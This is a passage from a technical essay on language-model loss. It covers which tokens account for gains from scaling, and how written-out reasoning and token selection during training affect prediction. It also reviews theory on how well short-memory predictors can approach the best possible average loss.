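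The pattern is also less universal than the English results suggest. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained five Chinese models with 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters and compared the models' surprisal with readers' eye movements. A small or mid-sized model fit best on news reports, while the largest model fit worst on encyclopedia-style passages and best on a detective novel. Genre alone can't explain this, since Oh and colleagues found that larger models fit worse on an Agatha Christie novel in English.

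Large gains on rare words also may not account for most of the change in average loss. *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that giving a model a larger vocabulary lowered its loss on the 2,500 most frequent words and raised it on the 20,000 rarest. The overall loss still fell because the frequent words make up so much of the text.

### Where a small reasoning model goes astray

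Loss weights all tokens equally, but some affect the final answer much more than others. *R2R* (Fu, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters, both of which write out their reasoning before they answer. On three sets of hard mathematics, science and programming questions, the smaller model averaged 10 percent correct and the larger one 50 percent.

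Fu and colleagues took 7.6 million tokens that the larger model had written and checked which token the smaller model would have chosen at each position. Where the choices differed, the larger model completed the sentence from each one, and a third model judged whether the meaning had changed. If it had, they called the token divergent.

| Type of question | Different choice | Divergent |
|---|---|---|
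| Mathematics | 6.8% | 2.8% |
| Code | 10.3% | 4.7% |
| Question answering | 20.2% | 9.7% |
| All | 10.8% | 4.9% |

More than half of the differences were harmless, such as "let us" instead of "let's". Rare tokens were more likely to be divergent, in line with the reading studies. Fu and colleagues then trained a small network to detect likely divergences and hand those positions to the larger model. When the larger model wrote 11 to 15 percent of the tokens, average accuracy was 46 percent, which is 92 percent of the larger model's accuracy on its own.

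Fu and colleagues found that a small minority of tokens accounts for most of the difference between the larger and smaller models' results, but this doesn't show what those tokens require. The rate of divergent tokens was highest for question answering, where missing facts may matter more, but mathematical text also contains more symbols that a model can simply repeat, which may lower its rate. A divergent token isn't necessarily a mistake. In one example, the larger model calls the square of 9,999 hard and rewrites it, while the smaller one would state a result at once. The method compares only the models' top choices, on text that the larger model wrote, so its results can't be converted into nats of loss on ordinary writing.

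### What facts cost in parameters

Larger models recall more facts, and the relation is regular enough to estimate a model's size from its factual accuracy. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses 1,400 questions in seven grades of obscurity that cannot be answered by reasoning, such as the founding year of a minor institution. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of the parameter count, which explained 91 percent of the variation. Newer models did not score significantly higher than older ones of the same size. Li contrasts this with reasoning benchmarks, on which small models have quickly caught up with older large ones.

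How often a topic appears in the training data matters as well. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references existed. For 16 models with known sizes, they fitted

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma)$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters, $S$ is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function used for learning times. The two quantities explained 60 percent of the variation. In the middle of the range, a tenfold larger Llama model scores about 0.22 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, while a topic with ten times as many works scores only about 0.08 higher.

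These studies show that larger models use some of their extra capacity for rare facts, but not how much. Li divides a model's parameters into shares for facts, procedures and language, but doesn't measure those shares. Smith and colleagues think their results are consistent with models using about half their parameters for things other than facts. That estimate depends on a reference slope, and to get that slope they assumed values for two unknown exponents.

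*How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At 20 training tokens per parameter, that is 0.18 bits, or 0.12 nats, per training token. The unpredictable part of the loss in the Chinchilla fit averages 1.82 nats per token, so a model has room to store less than a tenth of it. The 2025 paper also finds that models memorize until their capacity is full and only then start to generalize. A model near that limit lowers its loss most by storing information that will come up again, including facts.

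A rough calculation can compare storing facts with tracking state as uses of a model's parameters. Li estimates that a founding year takes about 9 bits once the plausible era is known. At 3.6 bits per parameter, that is 2.5 parameters, not counting those needed to recognize the institution. Knowing the year saves 9 bits, or 6.2 nats, each time it comes up. If it comes up once in 10 billion tokens, the saving is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats per token per parameter. Keeping track of which characters are alive saves 0.00007 nats per token in the earlier example, which would justify using up to about 270,000 parameters. For a model that has already stored those facts and is now learning ones that appear once in a trillion tokens, tracking the characters would justify up to about 27 million.

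This fits nostalgebraist's point that a great deal is still left to memorize. But nobody knows how many parameters it takes to track deaths, and a model can reuse the same machinery to track other kinds of state, which would make it a better use of parameters. Some developers are trying to reduce the competition for parameters. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) describes a network that has a large separate bank of parameters and loads only the part relevant to the current text. Its designers expect rare facts to collect in the bank and common knowledge and reasoning to stay in the core.

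### Names that depend on latent state

Some names can be predicted from memory, but others require tracking latent state. "Presley" after "Elvis" requires memory, while "Ruth" after "Only one of them got wet" requires knowing who has the umbrella. Oh and Schuler's category of names includes both kinds, so the evidence on rare words and facts does not show that the last nats come only from memorized knowledge. Similarly, a noun may be hard to predict because it is obscure or because it depends on what has happened. Li and Merrill's example is "John took the book and gave it to Mary. Mary grabbed her", where "reading glasses" becomes more likely because Mary now has the book.

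They think such cases explain why their hybrid gains most on content words, since recurrent layers are in theory better at updating a state. To test this, they wrote short texts that gave two people or objects different properties, added 32 to 1,024 tokens of filler, and measured which of two words the models preferred. When the models had to identify which entity had a given property, the hybrid stayed above chance at every distance, while the transformer fell below chance at some intermediate distances. This supports their explanation, but the texts are artificial. The two models also differ in design, not size, so the result is only weak evidence about what a transformer gains by growing.

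Li and Merrill also prove that if the next token must come from a known class of $V$ tokens, information from the context can lower the loss by at most $\ln V$. This limit is 0.69 nats for a choice between "he" and "she" and 6.9 nats for a choice among 1,000 nouns. Ranking categories by the average gap in loss between the two models will therefore put obscure nouns above choices between people already in the story, whatever the larger model has learned.

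The filters have a similar bias. Arora and colleagues' recall tokens do not include "Ruth" in the umbrella story, because no earlier "Ruth" follows a colon. The name falls among the other 93.6 percent of tokens, which range from "the" to chemical formulas. To isolate words that depend on state, Li and Merrill kept only certain content words and dropped every token that completes a repeated sequence of up to four tokens. Taken literally, this includes sequences of one token, so the filter removes any name already mentioned in the text.

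None of these studies separates names that a model retrieves from names that it chooses by tracking events, or rare words that it remembers from rare words that it infers. The copying explanation is weakest when both models are transformers of different sizes. In Arora and colleagues' comparison of two such models, recall tokens contributed less than 4 percent of the gain. The factual explanation has much better support, because knowledge of rare facts keeps growing with size and larger models gain most on rare words. But these studies do not measure how many nats of the gain from a large transformer to a larger one come from facts, so state tracking could contribute well over the 0.00007 nats in the example of the dead character.

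## Which tokens explicit reasoning helps to predict

A more direct way to separate inferred names from retrieved ones is to let a model reason before it predicts. After "Only one of them got wet:", for example, the model might first write "Tom has the umbrella, so Ruth has none" and then predict the name. If this lowers its loss on "Ruth", inference helped predict that token. If its loss on "the" or on a stranger's username stays the same, inference probably did not help with those tokens. *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes explicit reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, from implicit reasoning, which takes place in its hidden activations. Researchers call the written steps a thought or a chain of thought.

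### What a thought can add

The gain from a thought $c$ at a token $x$ is

$$\text{gain}(x) = \ln P(x \mid \text{context}, c) - \ln P(x \mid \text{context})$$

The model writes the thought from the context alone, before seeing $x$, so the thought contains no information about $x$ that the context lacks. The average gain on a group of tokens is therefore a lower bound on the excess loss there, and computing it doesn't require an estimate of the entropy floor. An ideal predictor would gain nothing from thoughts, as Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024) point out in *Quiet-STaR*.

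The measurement can miss tokens that depend on reasoning and count tokens that don't. A model that already tracks the umbrella in its activations will predict "Ruth" without generating a thought, so a thought won't help even though the token depends on reasoning. A thought can also help just by recalling a fact. Writing "the singer from Tupelo was Elvis Presley" would lower the loss on a later "Presley", but only through memory.

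### Thoughts after every token

Zelikman and colleagues trained a model to write thoughts at every position in ordinary web text. They started from Mistral 7B, an open model, and repeated three steps:

1. **Think.** After each token of a passage, the model writes several alternative thoughts of a fixed length, such as 16 tokens, between two special markers. Each thought can draw only on the text before it.
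2. **Talk.** The model predicts the next token both with and without the thought. A small added network, the mixing head, decides how much weight the prediction with the thought gets.
3. **Learn.** Each thought earns a reward according to how probable the mixed prediction made the real text that follows. Training then makes the better thoughts more likely.

If $X$ stands for the next few real tokens, the reward for thought $j$ is

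$$r_j = \ln p_j(X) - \ln \bar{p}(X)$$

where $p_j$ is the mixed prediction after that thought and $\bar{p}$ is the average over the thoughts at the same position. The reward covers several tokens because a thought is more likely to help with the content of what follows than with the exact next word. The mixing head turned out to be essential. Without it, the model quickly learned to ignore its thoughts.

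On average, the thoughts hardly improved prediction. They left most tokens unaffected but made a small fraction of difficult ones much easier to predict. This pattern is partly arithmetic, because a token's loss can fall by at most 0.05 nats if it starts at 0.05. But both sides of the dispute would also expect this pattern if inference matters only occasionally.

The tokens that the model predicted better are less favorable to Gwern's argument. Zelikman and colleagues found that thoughts helped most where the model had to recall something relevant, such as the name of a theorem or the start of the next step in a proof. In one example, a web page explains how magnesium nitride forms. The model begins to write out the reaction between magnesium and nitrogen in its thought, and then better predicts that the first step is heating the metal. The thought supplies knowledge of chemistry rather than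 a record of what has happened in the text.

The training also improved accuracy on two tests that it had not included. Training on OpenWebMath, a collection of technical web pages, raised accuracy from 5.9 to 10.9 percent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 36.3 to 47.2 percent on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. Training on the more general web pages of C4 raised accuracy to only 8.1 percent on GSM8K and 42.6 percent on CommonsenseQA. Zelikman and colleagues had chosen OpenWebMath because they expected more of its tokens to benefit from reasoning.

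### Rewarding a correct guess

Dong et al. (2025) used a simpler reward in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*. The model writes a long thought, then predicts the next token. It receives 1 if the prediction matches the text and 0 otherwise. Because most tokens are easy to predict, they used a small model to find positions where the next token was uncertain, and trained only on those. The text came from 4,428 competition mathematics problems and their solutions.

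They then compared accuracy on new text, at positions above three levels of uncertainty, measured by the entropy of a model's direct prediction.

| Entropy of the position | Direct prediction | With thoughts, before training | With thoughts, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.5 | 41.6% | 3.3% | 45.1% |
| above 1.0 | 29.5% | 1.7% | 33.6% |
| above 1.5 | 20.4% | 1.4% | 23.8% |

The starting model could already solve mathematics problems by reasoning, but its thoughts did not help it predict the next token until it had trained on that task. So when untrained thoughts don't help predict a token, that isn't evidence that the token can be predicted without inference. After training, reasoning improved on direct prediction by 3 to 4 points at every level of token uncertainty, and the gain did not grow as uncertainty increased.

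These are gains in accuracy, and loss can behave differently. A model that puts all its probability on one guess has an infinite loss as soon as it is wrong, however often it is right. The thoughts can also be shortcuts written out in words rather than inferences about the subject. In one example, a text on the length of vectors reaches the words "go over some", and the model's thought is about which phrases are common there, such as "examples", "steps" or "methods".

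The trained model also did better on questions it had not practiced. With reasoning, its score rose from 68.9 to 71.1 percent on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, and from 36.1 to 39.0 percent on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions.

### Rewarding the gain itself

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025) used the gain in log-probability from a thought as the reward in *RLP*. The comparison prediction, made without a thought, comes from a slowly updated average of the model's own past parameters. They prove that the expected reward equals the reduction in loss that the thought brings. Since the reward is small on easy tokens, they trained on one randomly chosen token per document without filtering the text.

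They compared this with ordinary training on the same text, starting from a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The scores are averages in percent.

| | Mathematics tests | Science and general knowledge tests | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 24.4 | 34.5 | 30.3 |
| Ordinary training | 30.8 | 32.0 | 30.9 |
| Thoughts rewarded by gain | 31.7 | 39.7 | 36.0 |

In mathematics, where reasoning should matter most, rewarding thoughts beat ordinary training by only one point. The gap was larger in the other tests, partly because ordinary training lowered the scores there. All three models then had the same further training on worked solutions and checkable answers, after which their overall averages were 39.3, 39.9 and 42.5. Rewarding thoughts raised the overall average of a 12-billion-parameter model from 42.8 to 61.3, but after both versions had the further training, they differed by only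 about five points in each group of tests.

### A better baseline

A model that practiced writing thoughts may score higher because of the text it practiced on. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?*, using brief human solutions to competition problems. They point out that earlier comparisons were unfair to ordinary training, because a model trained only on such solutions stops writing long chains of thought and its test scores fall sharply. In Dong and colleagues' experiment, ordinary training on the same text cut accuracy on a set of problems from 51.2 to 10.7 percent.

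Tang and colleagues mixed the brief solutions with long worked ones that another model had written, and trained on the mixture by ordinary next-token prediction. All models then went through the same final stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems repeatedly and training makes successful attempts more likely. The model trained on the mixture averaged 67.4 percent across six sets of competition problems, compared with 64.2 percent for Dong and colleagues' method and 63.6 percent for a version that predicts whole sentences. Those two methods each used more than 60 times as much computing time. Adding either kind of thought training after the mixture did not improve the results.

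The order of the training data mattered more than the thoughts. When Tang and colleagues trained on the same two kinds of text one after the other instead of together, the average was only 51.7 percent. Exposure to the text therefore explains much of the effect attributed to reasoning in earlier comparisons.

Like Dong and colleagues, they selected tokens with high entropy, in this case the top 20 percent, and they tracked accuracy on 2,048 of them. Direct prediction was right on about 48 percent throughout training, while prediction with thoughts rose from 29 percent to 55. If thoughts changed nothing on the other tokens, the final advantage of 7 points on a fifth of the tokens means that they corrected a net 1.4 percent of all tokens.

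Tang and colleagues find that the model already gets nearly half of the high-entropy tokens right, and conclude that entropy does not identify tokens that are hard to reason about. This does not quite follow, because a model that guesses between "Ruth" and "Tom" is also right half the time, and the token still depends on reasoning. Tang and colleagues' stronger evidence is that the thoughts got shorter during training and settled into a few templates that completed the nearby phrase. When they changed the training to keep the thoughts long and varied, the final scores were slightly lower.

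### More computation per token

A thought of 16 tokens also gives the network 16 more passes of computation before it predicts. Researchers can test whether this extra computation is enough by inserting meaningless tokens. Zelikman and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single "pause" token raised a model's CommonsenseQA score from 26.9 to only 28.8 percent and lowered its GSM8K score. The words in a thought therefore seem to matter, although the experiments with thoughts and with the pause token used different models and training. However, *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) cites a result in which transformers learned to solve problems with meaningless filler in place of a chain of thought.

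Drawing an inference takes computation, so inference and extra computation are not competing explanations. For the last nats, it matters whether a network could do the same work in a single pass. If it could, scaling up the network might remove this part of the excess loss. Otherwise, the network's loss on these tokens would stay above the floor however much text it had seen. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) explores the first possibility by shortening the thoughts in stages until the model predicts the next token directly. *LoopRPT* (2026) takes a middle course by running the network's layers repeatedly instead of writing out thoughts, and applies its special training only to the highest-entropy tokens.

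Another approach is to put thoughts into the training text. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues insert reasoning into existing documents and then have a stronger model judge how useful the trained model's own thoughts are. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) reports that a model trained on 100 billion tokens of text with added thoughts scored about as well as Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on 150 times as many tokens. Its training loss was also far lower than that of a model trained on the original documents. But its loss is averaged over the added thoughts as well as the documents, and the thoughts may be easier to predict, so the lower loss does not mean that the model predicts the original documents better.

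### Training on selected tokens

A developer can also change which tokens count without adding any thoughts. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *Rho-1*, continued the training of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 15 billion tokens of OpenWebMath. They tracked the loss on about 320,000 held-out tokens and sorted these into four groups:

| Loss on the token during training | Share of tokens |
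|---|---|
| Low throughout | 51% |
| High, then low | 26% |
| Low, then high | 12% |
| High throughout | 11% |

Only a quarter of the tokens improved much. Lin and colleagues found that many of the tokens that stayed high were noise.

Their method concentrates training on tokens that the model can still learn. They first train a reference model on 500 million tokens of high-quality mathematical text, part of it written by GPT models. For each token in the larger collection they then compute

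$$\ell_{\text{current model}}(x) - \ell_{\text{reference model}}(x)$$

and train only on the tokens with the largest differences, 60 percent of the total for TinyLlama. The model still reads the whole text, but the other tokens do not count toward its loss. Lin and colleagues call the difference "excess loss", but it is measured against another model, not against the entropy floor.

On nine tests, mostly of mathematics, training on the selected tokens gave an average score of 38.1 percent, compared with 21.6 percent for ordinary training on the same pages. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the averages were 66.2 and 55.8 percent. Lower loss on the selected tokens was associated with better mathematics scores, but lower loss on the rejected tokens was associated with worse scores. The average loss over all tokens combines both, so it was a poor guide to mathematical ability.

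That does not mean that predicting the selected tokens depends on reasoning. Most of them were closely related to mathematics, and the reference model favored text resembling the tests. To separate the effect of this preference from that of token selection, Lin and colleagues ran a control in which they trained the reference model on OpenWebMath itself. On the six tests common to both experiments, the curated reference raised TinyLlama's average by 22.6 points, but the control raised it by at most 3.3. Most of the gain thus came from a better data mix, much as reweighting whole samples by learning time made the loss fall faster. Further training on 69,000 worked examples reduced the advantage on mathematics tests to 6.2 points for the small model and 2.7 for the larger one.

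### Choices in a model's own reasoning

*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studied reinforcement learning on checkable problems. It measured the entropy of each token in more than a million tokens of solutions to competition problems, written by the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. About half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and only a fifth were above 0.672 nats, close to the 0.693 nats of an even choice between two words. The most uncertain tokens were often words that set the direction of an argument, such as "however", "suppose" and "because". The least uncertain were mostly word endings and pieces of code or formulas.

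They then trained models with reinforcement learning, updating them only on the most uncertain 20 percent of tokens in each batch. The figures are averages over six mathematics tests.

| Starting model | Trained on all tokens | Trained on top 20% | Increase in answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 53.7% | 54.2% | 37% |
| 14 billion | 61.4% | 64.4% | 61% |
| 32 billion | 66.6% | 70.7% | 24% |

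Training on the other 80 percent alone gave much worse results. The models trained on the uncertain tokens also wrote longer answers, which may explain some of their advantage. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the smallest model's answers grew by more than a third and its accuracy barely changed.

Later work has narrowed the result. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) filtered tokens only in failed attempts. For a model that uses Python to solve problems, dropping the least uncertain tenth of these tokens raised the best accuracy from 37.0 to 39.4 percent, but keeping only the most uncertain fifth lowered it to 32.2 percent. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that the high-entropy tokens include many ordinary function words. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) instead sorts tokens by how widely the model's attention spreads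 over the earlier text. According to the paper, tokens with narrow attention provide stable support for learning, while those with broad attention carry a harder and more erratic signal.

Entropy also means something different here. In a web page, the writer has already chosen the next token, and a model can be right or wrong about it. When a model writes its own solution, it chooses the token itself, and training rewards whatever leads to a correct answer. The finding that a few choices matter most is therefore evidence about solving problems, and the share of tokens that depends on inference may differ in human writing.

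### Two opening tokens

In an extreme case, a model's test score nearly doubled with almost no change in its predictions. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) took Olmo-3-7B before any reinforcement learning and forced its answers to begin with a period, a blank line and the word "Okay", which together make two tokens. Its accuracy on 500 mathematics problems rose from 42 to 78 percent, slightly above the 75 percent of a version trained with reinforcement learning. Some other openings led to answers about twice as long but to lower accuracy than no fixed opening, so length alone did not explain the gain.

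Reinforcement learning had taught the model much the same thing, by raising the probability of this opening from 0.14 to 0.65. After the first two tokens, the two versions' predictions were nearly the same wherever the preceding text was the same. On an answer of 6,700 tokens, the average length with this opening, the change at the start lowers the loss by

$$\frac{1}{6{,}700}\ln\frac{0.65}{0.14} \approx 0.0002 \text{ nats per token}$$

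This gain, like the gain from tracking who is alive, is too small to notice in an average loss. Average loss is therefore a weak signal of how well a model will reason when given a problem.

It may still reflect how the model acquired the ability. In the last stage of Olmo's ordinary training, "Okay" opens 83 percent of the reasoning examples, which other models had written. Wang, Dravid and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" in a smaller version of this training text and trained the model again. Answers that began with "Chicken" were then right 37.2 percent of the time, compared with 2.4 percent without the replacement. The model had learned to reason after a particular word by predicting the tokens of those examples, and its loss on them presumably fell as a result. But the examples were synthetic, so the experiment doesn't show how much of this ability a model would gain from predicting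 what people write.

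## Why a predictor with short memory can come close on average

Remembering the distant past can make little difference to a model's average loss, just as the two opening tokens that nearly doubled Olmo's test score barely changed its average loss. *Prediction with a Short Memory* (Sharan, Kakade and colleagues, 2016) proved that a predictor that sees only the most recent stretch of a text can come close to the lowest possible average loss, even if the text depends on things that happened much earlier. This is the strongest theoretical argument that a model can reach low loss without keeping track of the distant past.

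### The price of forgetting

The theorem depends on the mutual information $I$ between a text's past and future, which is the number of nats by which knowing everything before some point lowers an ideal predictor's total loss on everything after it. Suppose the early chapters of a novel affect the rest only by establishing whether Ruth or Tom has the umbrella, both are equally likely, and the later text eventually makes clear who has it. Then $I$ is about 0.69 nats. With a hundred unrelated facts of this kind, it is about 69 nats.

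Now take the best predictor that sees only the last $\ell$ tokens. It is an n-gram model with perfect statistics, which means that for every possible run of $\ell$ tokens it has the true probability of each continuation. Sharan and colleagues proved that its average excess loss, compared with an ideal predictor that sees the whole past, satisfies

$$\text{excess loss} \le \frac{I}{\ell}$$

If the past and the future share 100 nats and the window is 1,000 tokens long, the excess is at most 0.1 nats per token. That is close to the 0.08 nats that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated for the best public model. With a window of 10,000 tokens, the limit drops to 0.01.

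The proof shows that ignorance of the past can add only a limited amount to a predictor's loss. Imagine a reader who opens the novel at chapter nine. Whenever this reader predicts a word less well than someone who started on page one, that word carries information about the missing chapters. When the text says that Ruth got wet, the reader loses 0.69 nats but learns that Tom had the umbrella, and loses nothing more on that fact. Over the rest of the book, the reader's extra loss cannot exceed $I$, which is all that the missing chapters could have contributed.

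To make this exact, let $x_1, x_2, \dots$ be the tokens after the point where the reader starts. Mutual information splits into one term per token, and no term is negative, so

$$I \;\ge\; \sum_{t=1}^{\ell} I(\text{past};\, x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Each term on the right is the reader's average extra loss on token $t$. A predictor's window of $\ell$ tokens contains everything the reader has seen since starting, and usually some earlier text, so the predictor's extra loss on that token is no larger. So its extra losses over these $\ell$ tokens add up to at most $I$, and their average is at most $I/\ell$.

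This argument does not depend on the distance between a cause and its effect. Sharan and colleagues illustrate this with a machine that repeats the same long sequence of bits forever. The dependence on the past never fades, but a predictor needs only a short run of recent bits to work out where it is in the cycle. A few dozen are enough for a typical cycle of a million bits.

The result applies to hidden Markov models, in which a hidden state changes at random from step to step and determines the probabilities of the symbol emitted at each step. If there are $n$ possible states, the mutual information between past and future is at most $\ln n$ nats. For a million states this is 13.8 nats, so a window of 138 tokens reduces the excess to about 0.1 nats per token. A state made up of 100 independent yes-or-no facts has $2^{100}$ possible values, yet a predictor that has only the statistics of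 693-token sequences would be within about 0.1 nats per token of one that tracks all 100 facts perfectly.

### What the average leaves out

Sharan and colleagues regarded their theorem as very good news for tasks where the goal is low average error, such as forecasting prices or recognizing printed characters, because a simple method can succeed whatever the structure of the data. But for language, they read it as "a kind of negative result". If a predictor that cannot represent long dependencies can score well, average error is a poor way to train or evaluate systems that should represent them. Their example was *Sunspring*, a short science-fiction film whose script was written by a recurrent neural network. Most of its sentences make sense on their own, but the film has no plot.

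They suggested scoring a model only at selected points, as a reading comprehension test does, or giving more weight to less common words, though they suspected that their proof would extend to some weighted scores. Later experiments support their doubts about the average. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) reports that perplexity predicts task performance well on short texts but much less well on long ones, which fits Fang and colleagues' results with key tokens.

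Vakilian and colleagues argue that training on text in which most tokens need only a short context also biases models toward common completions. Their decoding method detects when a prediction depends on distant text and raises the probabilities of the tokens that the distant text makes more likely. This improved several models' answers to questions about long documents, so the models were already picking up relevant information from the distant text but giving it too little weight.

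A good average loss can be even more misleading when a model generates text, because each token it chooses becomes part of its context and small errors accumulate. *Recursive memory for prediction and generation* (Feng and Meng, 2026) studies predictors that compress the past into a memory of fixed size. For simple sources with two hidden states, a predictor can keep its error per token below a given level with the same amount of memory however long the text is. But to keep the total error over a continuation below a given level, it needs memory that grows with the logarithm of the length. So a memory large enough for a good average loss may be too small for writing a long story.

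### The data that counting would need

The theorem compares predictors that already know the true probabilities, but a real predictor has to learn them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are $50{,}000^{10}$, or about $10^{47}$, possible contexts of ten tokens, while a very large training set has around $10^{13}$ tokens. Most of those contexts are gibberish, but the number of plausible contexts also grows exponentially with length. If English has about 2 nats of entropy per token, there are about $e^{2000}$, or $10^{869}$, plausible contexts of 1,000 tokens, far too many for a table of counts to cover.

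Sharan and colleagues constructed sources for which even a cleverer learner probably could not get the same result from much less data. Each source first emits a series of random symbols, which stand for 0 or 1 according to a fixed secret code. It then emits several bits, each of which depends, with occasional errors, on whether a certain group of the hidden values contains an odd or even number of ones. Small subsets of the symbols contain no information about these bits, so a learner cannot build up to the answer from partial patterns.

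The proof assumes that no efficient program can distinguish a long list of random constraints from a list that a secret code almost satisfies. Other researchers have proved this assumption for several broad classes of program, but not for all. If it holds, any efficient learner aiming for error $\epsilon$ needs an amount of data that grows exponentially with $\ln n/\epsilon$, the same kind of growth that makes counting impractical.

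Computation limits the learner more than data does. A hidden Markov model with 1,000 states and 50,000 symbols has about 51 million parameters, and a learner with unlimited computing time could estimate them well enough from a number of observations proportional to that count. A table of counts with an error of at most 0.1 would need a window of 69 tokens, which has about $10^{324}$ possible contexts. Modeling the hidden state can therefore take far less data than using a table, if the learner can find the right model. This saving is a stronger reason to expect world models than the loss itself, and it resembles Gwern's argument that a general procedure for addition eventually takes less space than a table of sums.

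But these sources are worst cases. Changing one symbol can change the answer completely, whereas a typo in a novel rarely changes the plot. Sharan and colleagues hoped that less fragile sources might be much easier to learn. Neural networks do learn from ordinary text without seeing every context, because they treat similar contexts alike. But the theorem guarantees only that a good short-memory predictor exists, not that a network that generalizes this way will come close to it.

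Some sources need about as long a window as the theorem gives, even when the predictor has perfect knowledge of the source. Suppose a source emits 900 random bits, repeats the first 100, and then starts again with new random bits, and that the predictor knows where each cycle begins. A window of 899 bits never includes the original of a repeated bit, so the predictor loses 0.69 nats on a tenth of the sequence, or 0.0693 nats per bit on average. A 900-bit window would remove this loss. The past and the future share an average of 62.4 nats over the cycle, so the theorem's limit for the 899-bit window is 62.4/899, or 0.0694 nats per bit.

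### Shared information that keeps growing

The bound is informative only if $I$ is finite. In 1990 Wolfgang Hilberg replotted Shannon's guessing-game results and conjectured that the total entropy of a text grows roughly as the square root of its length. Later researchers restated this as a conjecture that the information shared by two neighboring stretches of text grows as a power of their length, $C^{\beta}$, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1. According to *Bounds for Algorithmic Mutual Information and a Unifilar Order Estimator* (2020), if this growth continues forever, the past and future of a text share infinitely many nats, and no hidden Markov model with a finite number of states can be an optimal model of language. $I/\ell$ is then infinite for every window.

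Language models have made it possible to test the conjecture on long texts. In *L2M*, Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.1 405B to estimate the information shared by neighboring blocks of old books and Wikipedia articles, and found that it grew as a power law over thousands of tokens. In *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026) studied documents of up to 131,008 tokens. With four open models, they scored each passage with and without the equally long passage before it, and took the difference as the shared information. This grew as a power of passage length, with an exponent of 0.60 to 0.66 in library books and 0.56 to 0.63 in scientific papers, over three orders of magnitude without leveling off.

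These estimates use real models in place of an ideal predictor, so they are not strict bounds in either direction. Chen and colleagues think their exponents are probably too low. Still, the four models that Lufkin and colleagues used gave similar curves despite their different sizes and designs. Computer code behaved differently, with each doubling of the context bringing roughly constant gains up to about 1,000 characters and declining gains only after that.

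A weaker form of the theorem holds when the information $I$ keeps growing, because the proof uses only the information the past gives about the next $\ell$ tokens. If that amount grows as $\ell^{\beta}$, the upper bound on the excess loss falls as $\ell^{\beta-1}$, which still approaches zero but much more slowly than $1/\ell$. Lufkin and colleagues also measured directly how much the loss falls when the context doubles. Across corpora, models and both kinds of measurement, the gain from further context shrank as a power of context length, with an exponent between 0.27 and 0.44. At those rates, halving the excess loss from a short window takes between 5 and 13 times as much context. If $I$ were finite, doubling the window would halve the bound.

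The earlier example, which assumed 100 nats of shared information, is probably too optimistic for books. In Hu and colleagues' tests, text more than 2,000 tokens back lowered Yi's loss by 0.09 nats per token. If we treat Yi's losses as those of an ideal predictor, the theorem implies that the past shares at least $2{,}000 \times 0.09 = 180$ nats with the next 2,000 tokens.

Some sources are easier to predict from a short window than text is. *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?* (Akman, Feldman Starosta, et al., 2026) analyzes hidden Markov sources in which a wrong initial belief about the state fades as more symbols arrive. The error from cutting off the context of these sources shrinks exponentially with the length of the window. The slow gains from longer windows in books and papers suggest that text is not a source of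 this kind, at least over the lengths researchers have measured.

### How training data extends usable context

A network may be able to see thousands of tokens and still have had too little training to use them. In *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) built a theory of scaling on this limit. Their starting point is that a model can learn to use a token $n$ places back only if the training data reveals some connection between tokens that far apart. They measure the connection by counting how often each pair of tokens occurs at that distance, compared with how often the pair would occur by chance. Its strength falls with distance as $n^{-\beta}$ (a different $\beta$ from the one for shared information). With $P$ training tokens, random fluctuations in the counts have a size of about $P^{-1/2}$ and hide any weaker connection.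 Setting the two equal gives the longest usable context:

$$n^*(P) \propto P^{1/(2\beta)}$$

The second ingredient is how much context helps. Let $H_n$ be the entropy of the next token given the previous $n$ tokens, and $H_\infty$ its limit for unlimited context. They assume that $H_n - H_\infty$ falls as $n^{-\gamma}$. If the model learns to use everything within its usable context quickly, most of the excess loss comes from text beyond that range, and it shrinks as

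$$L(P) - H_\infty \propto P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

Cagnetta and colleagues estimated the two exponents on TinyStories and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They obtained $\beta$ from counts alone and $\gamma$ from the losses of well-trained networks at different context lengths. Then they trained networks of about 100 to 600 million parameters on different amounts of text and compared the fall in loss with the prediction.

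| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent $\gamma$ | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| Correlation exponent $\beta$ | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Predicted exponent of the loss, $\gamma/(2\beta)$ | 0.185 | 0.141 |
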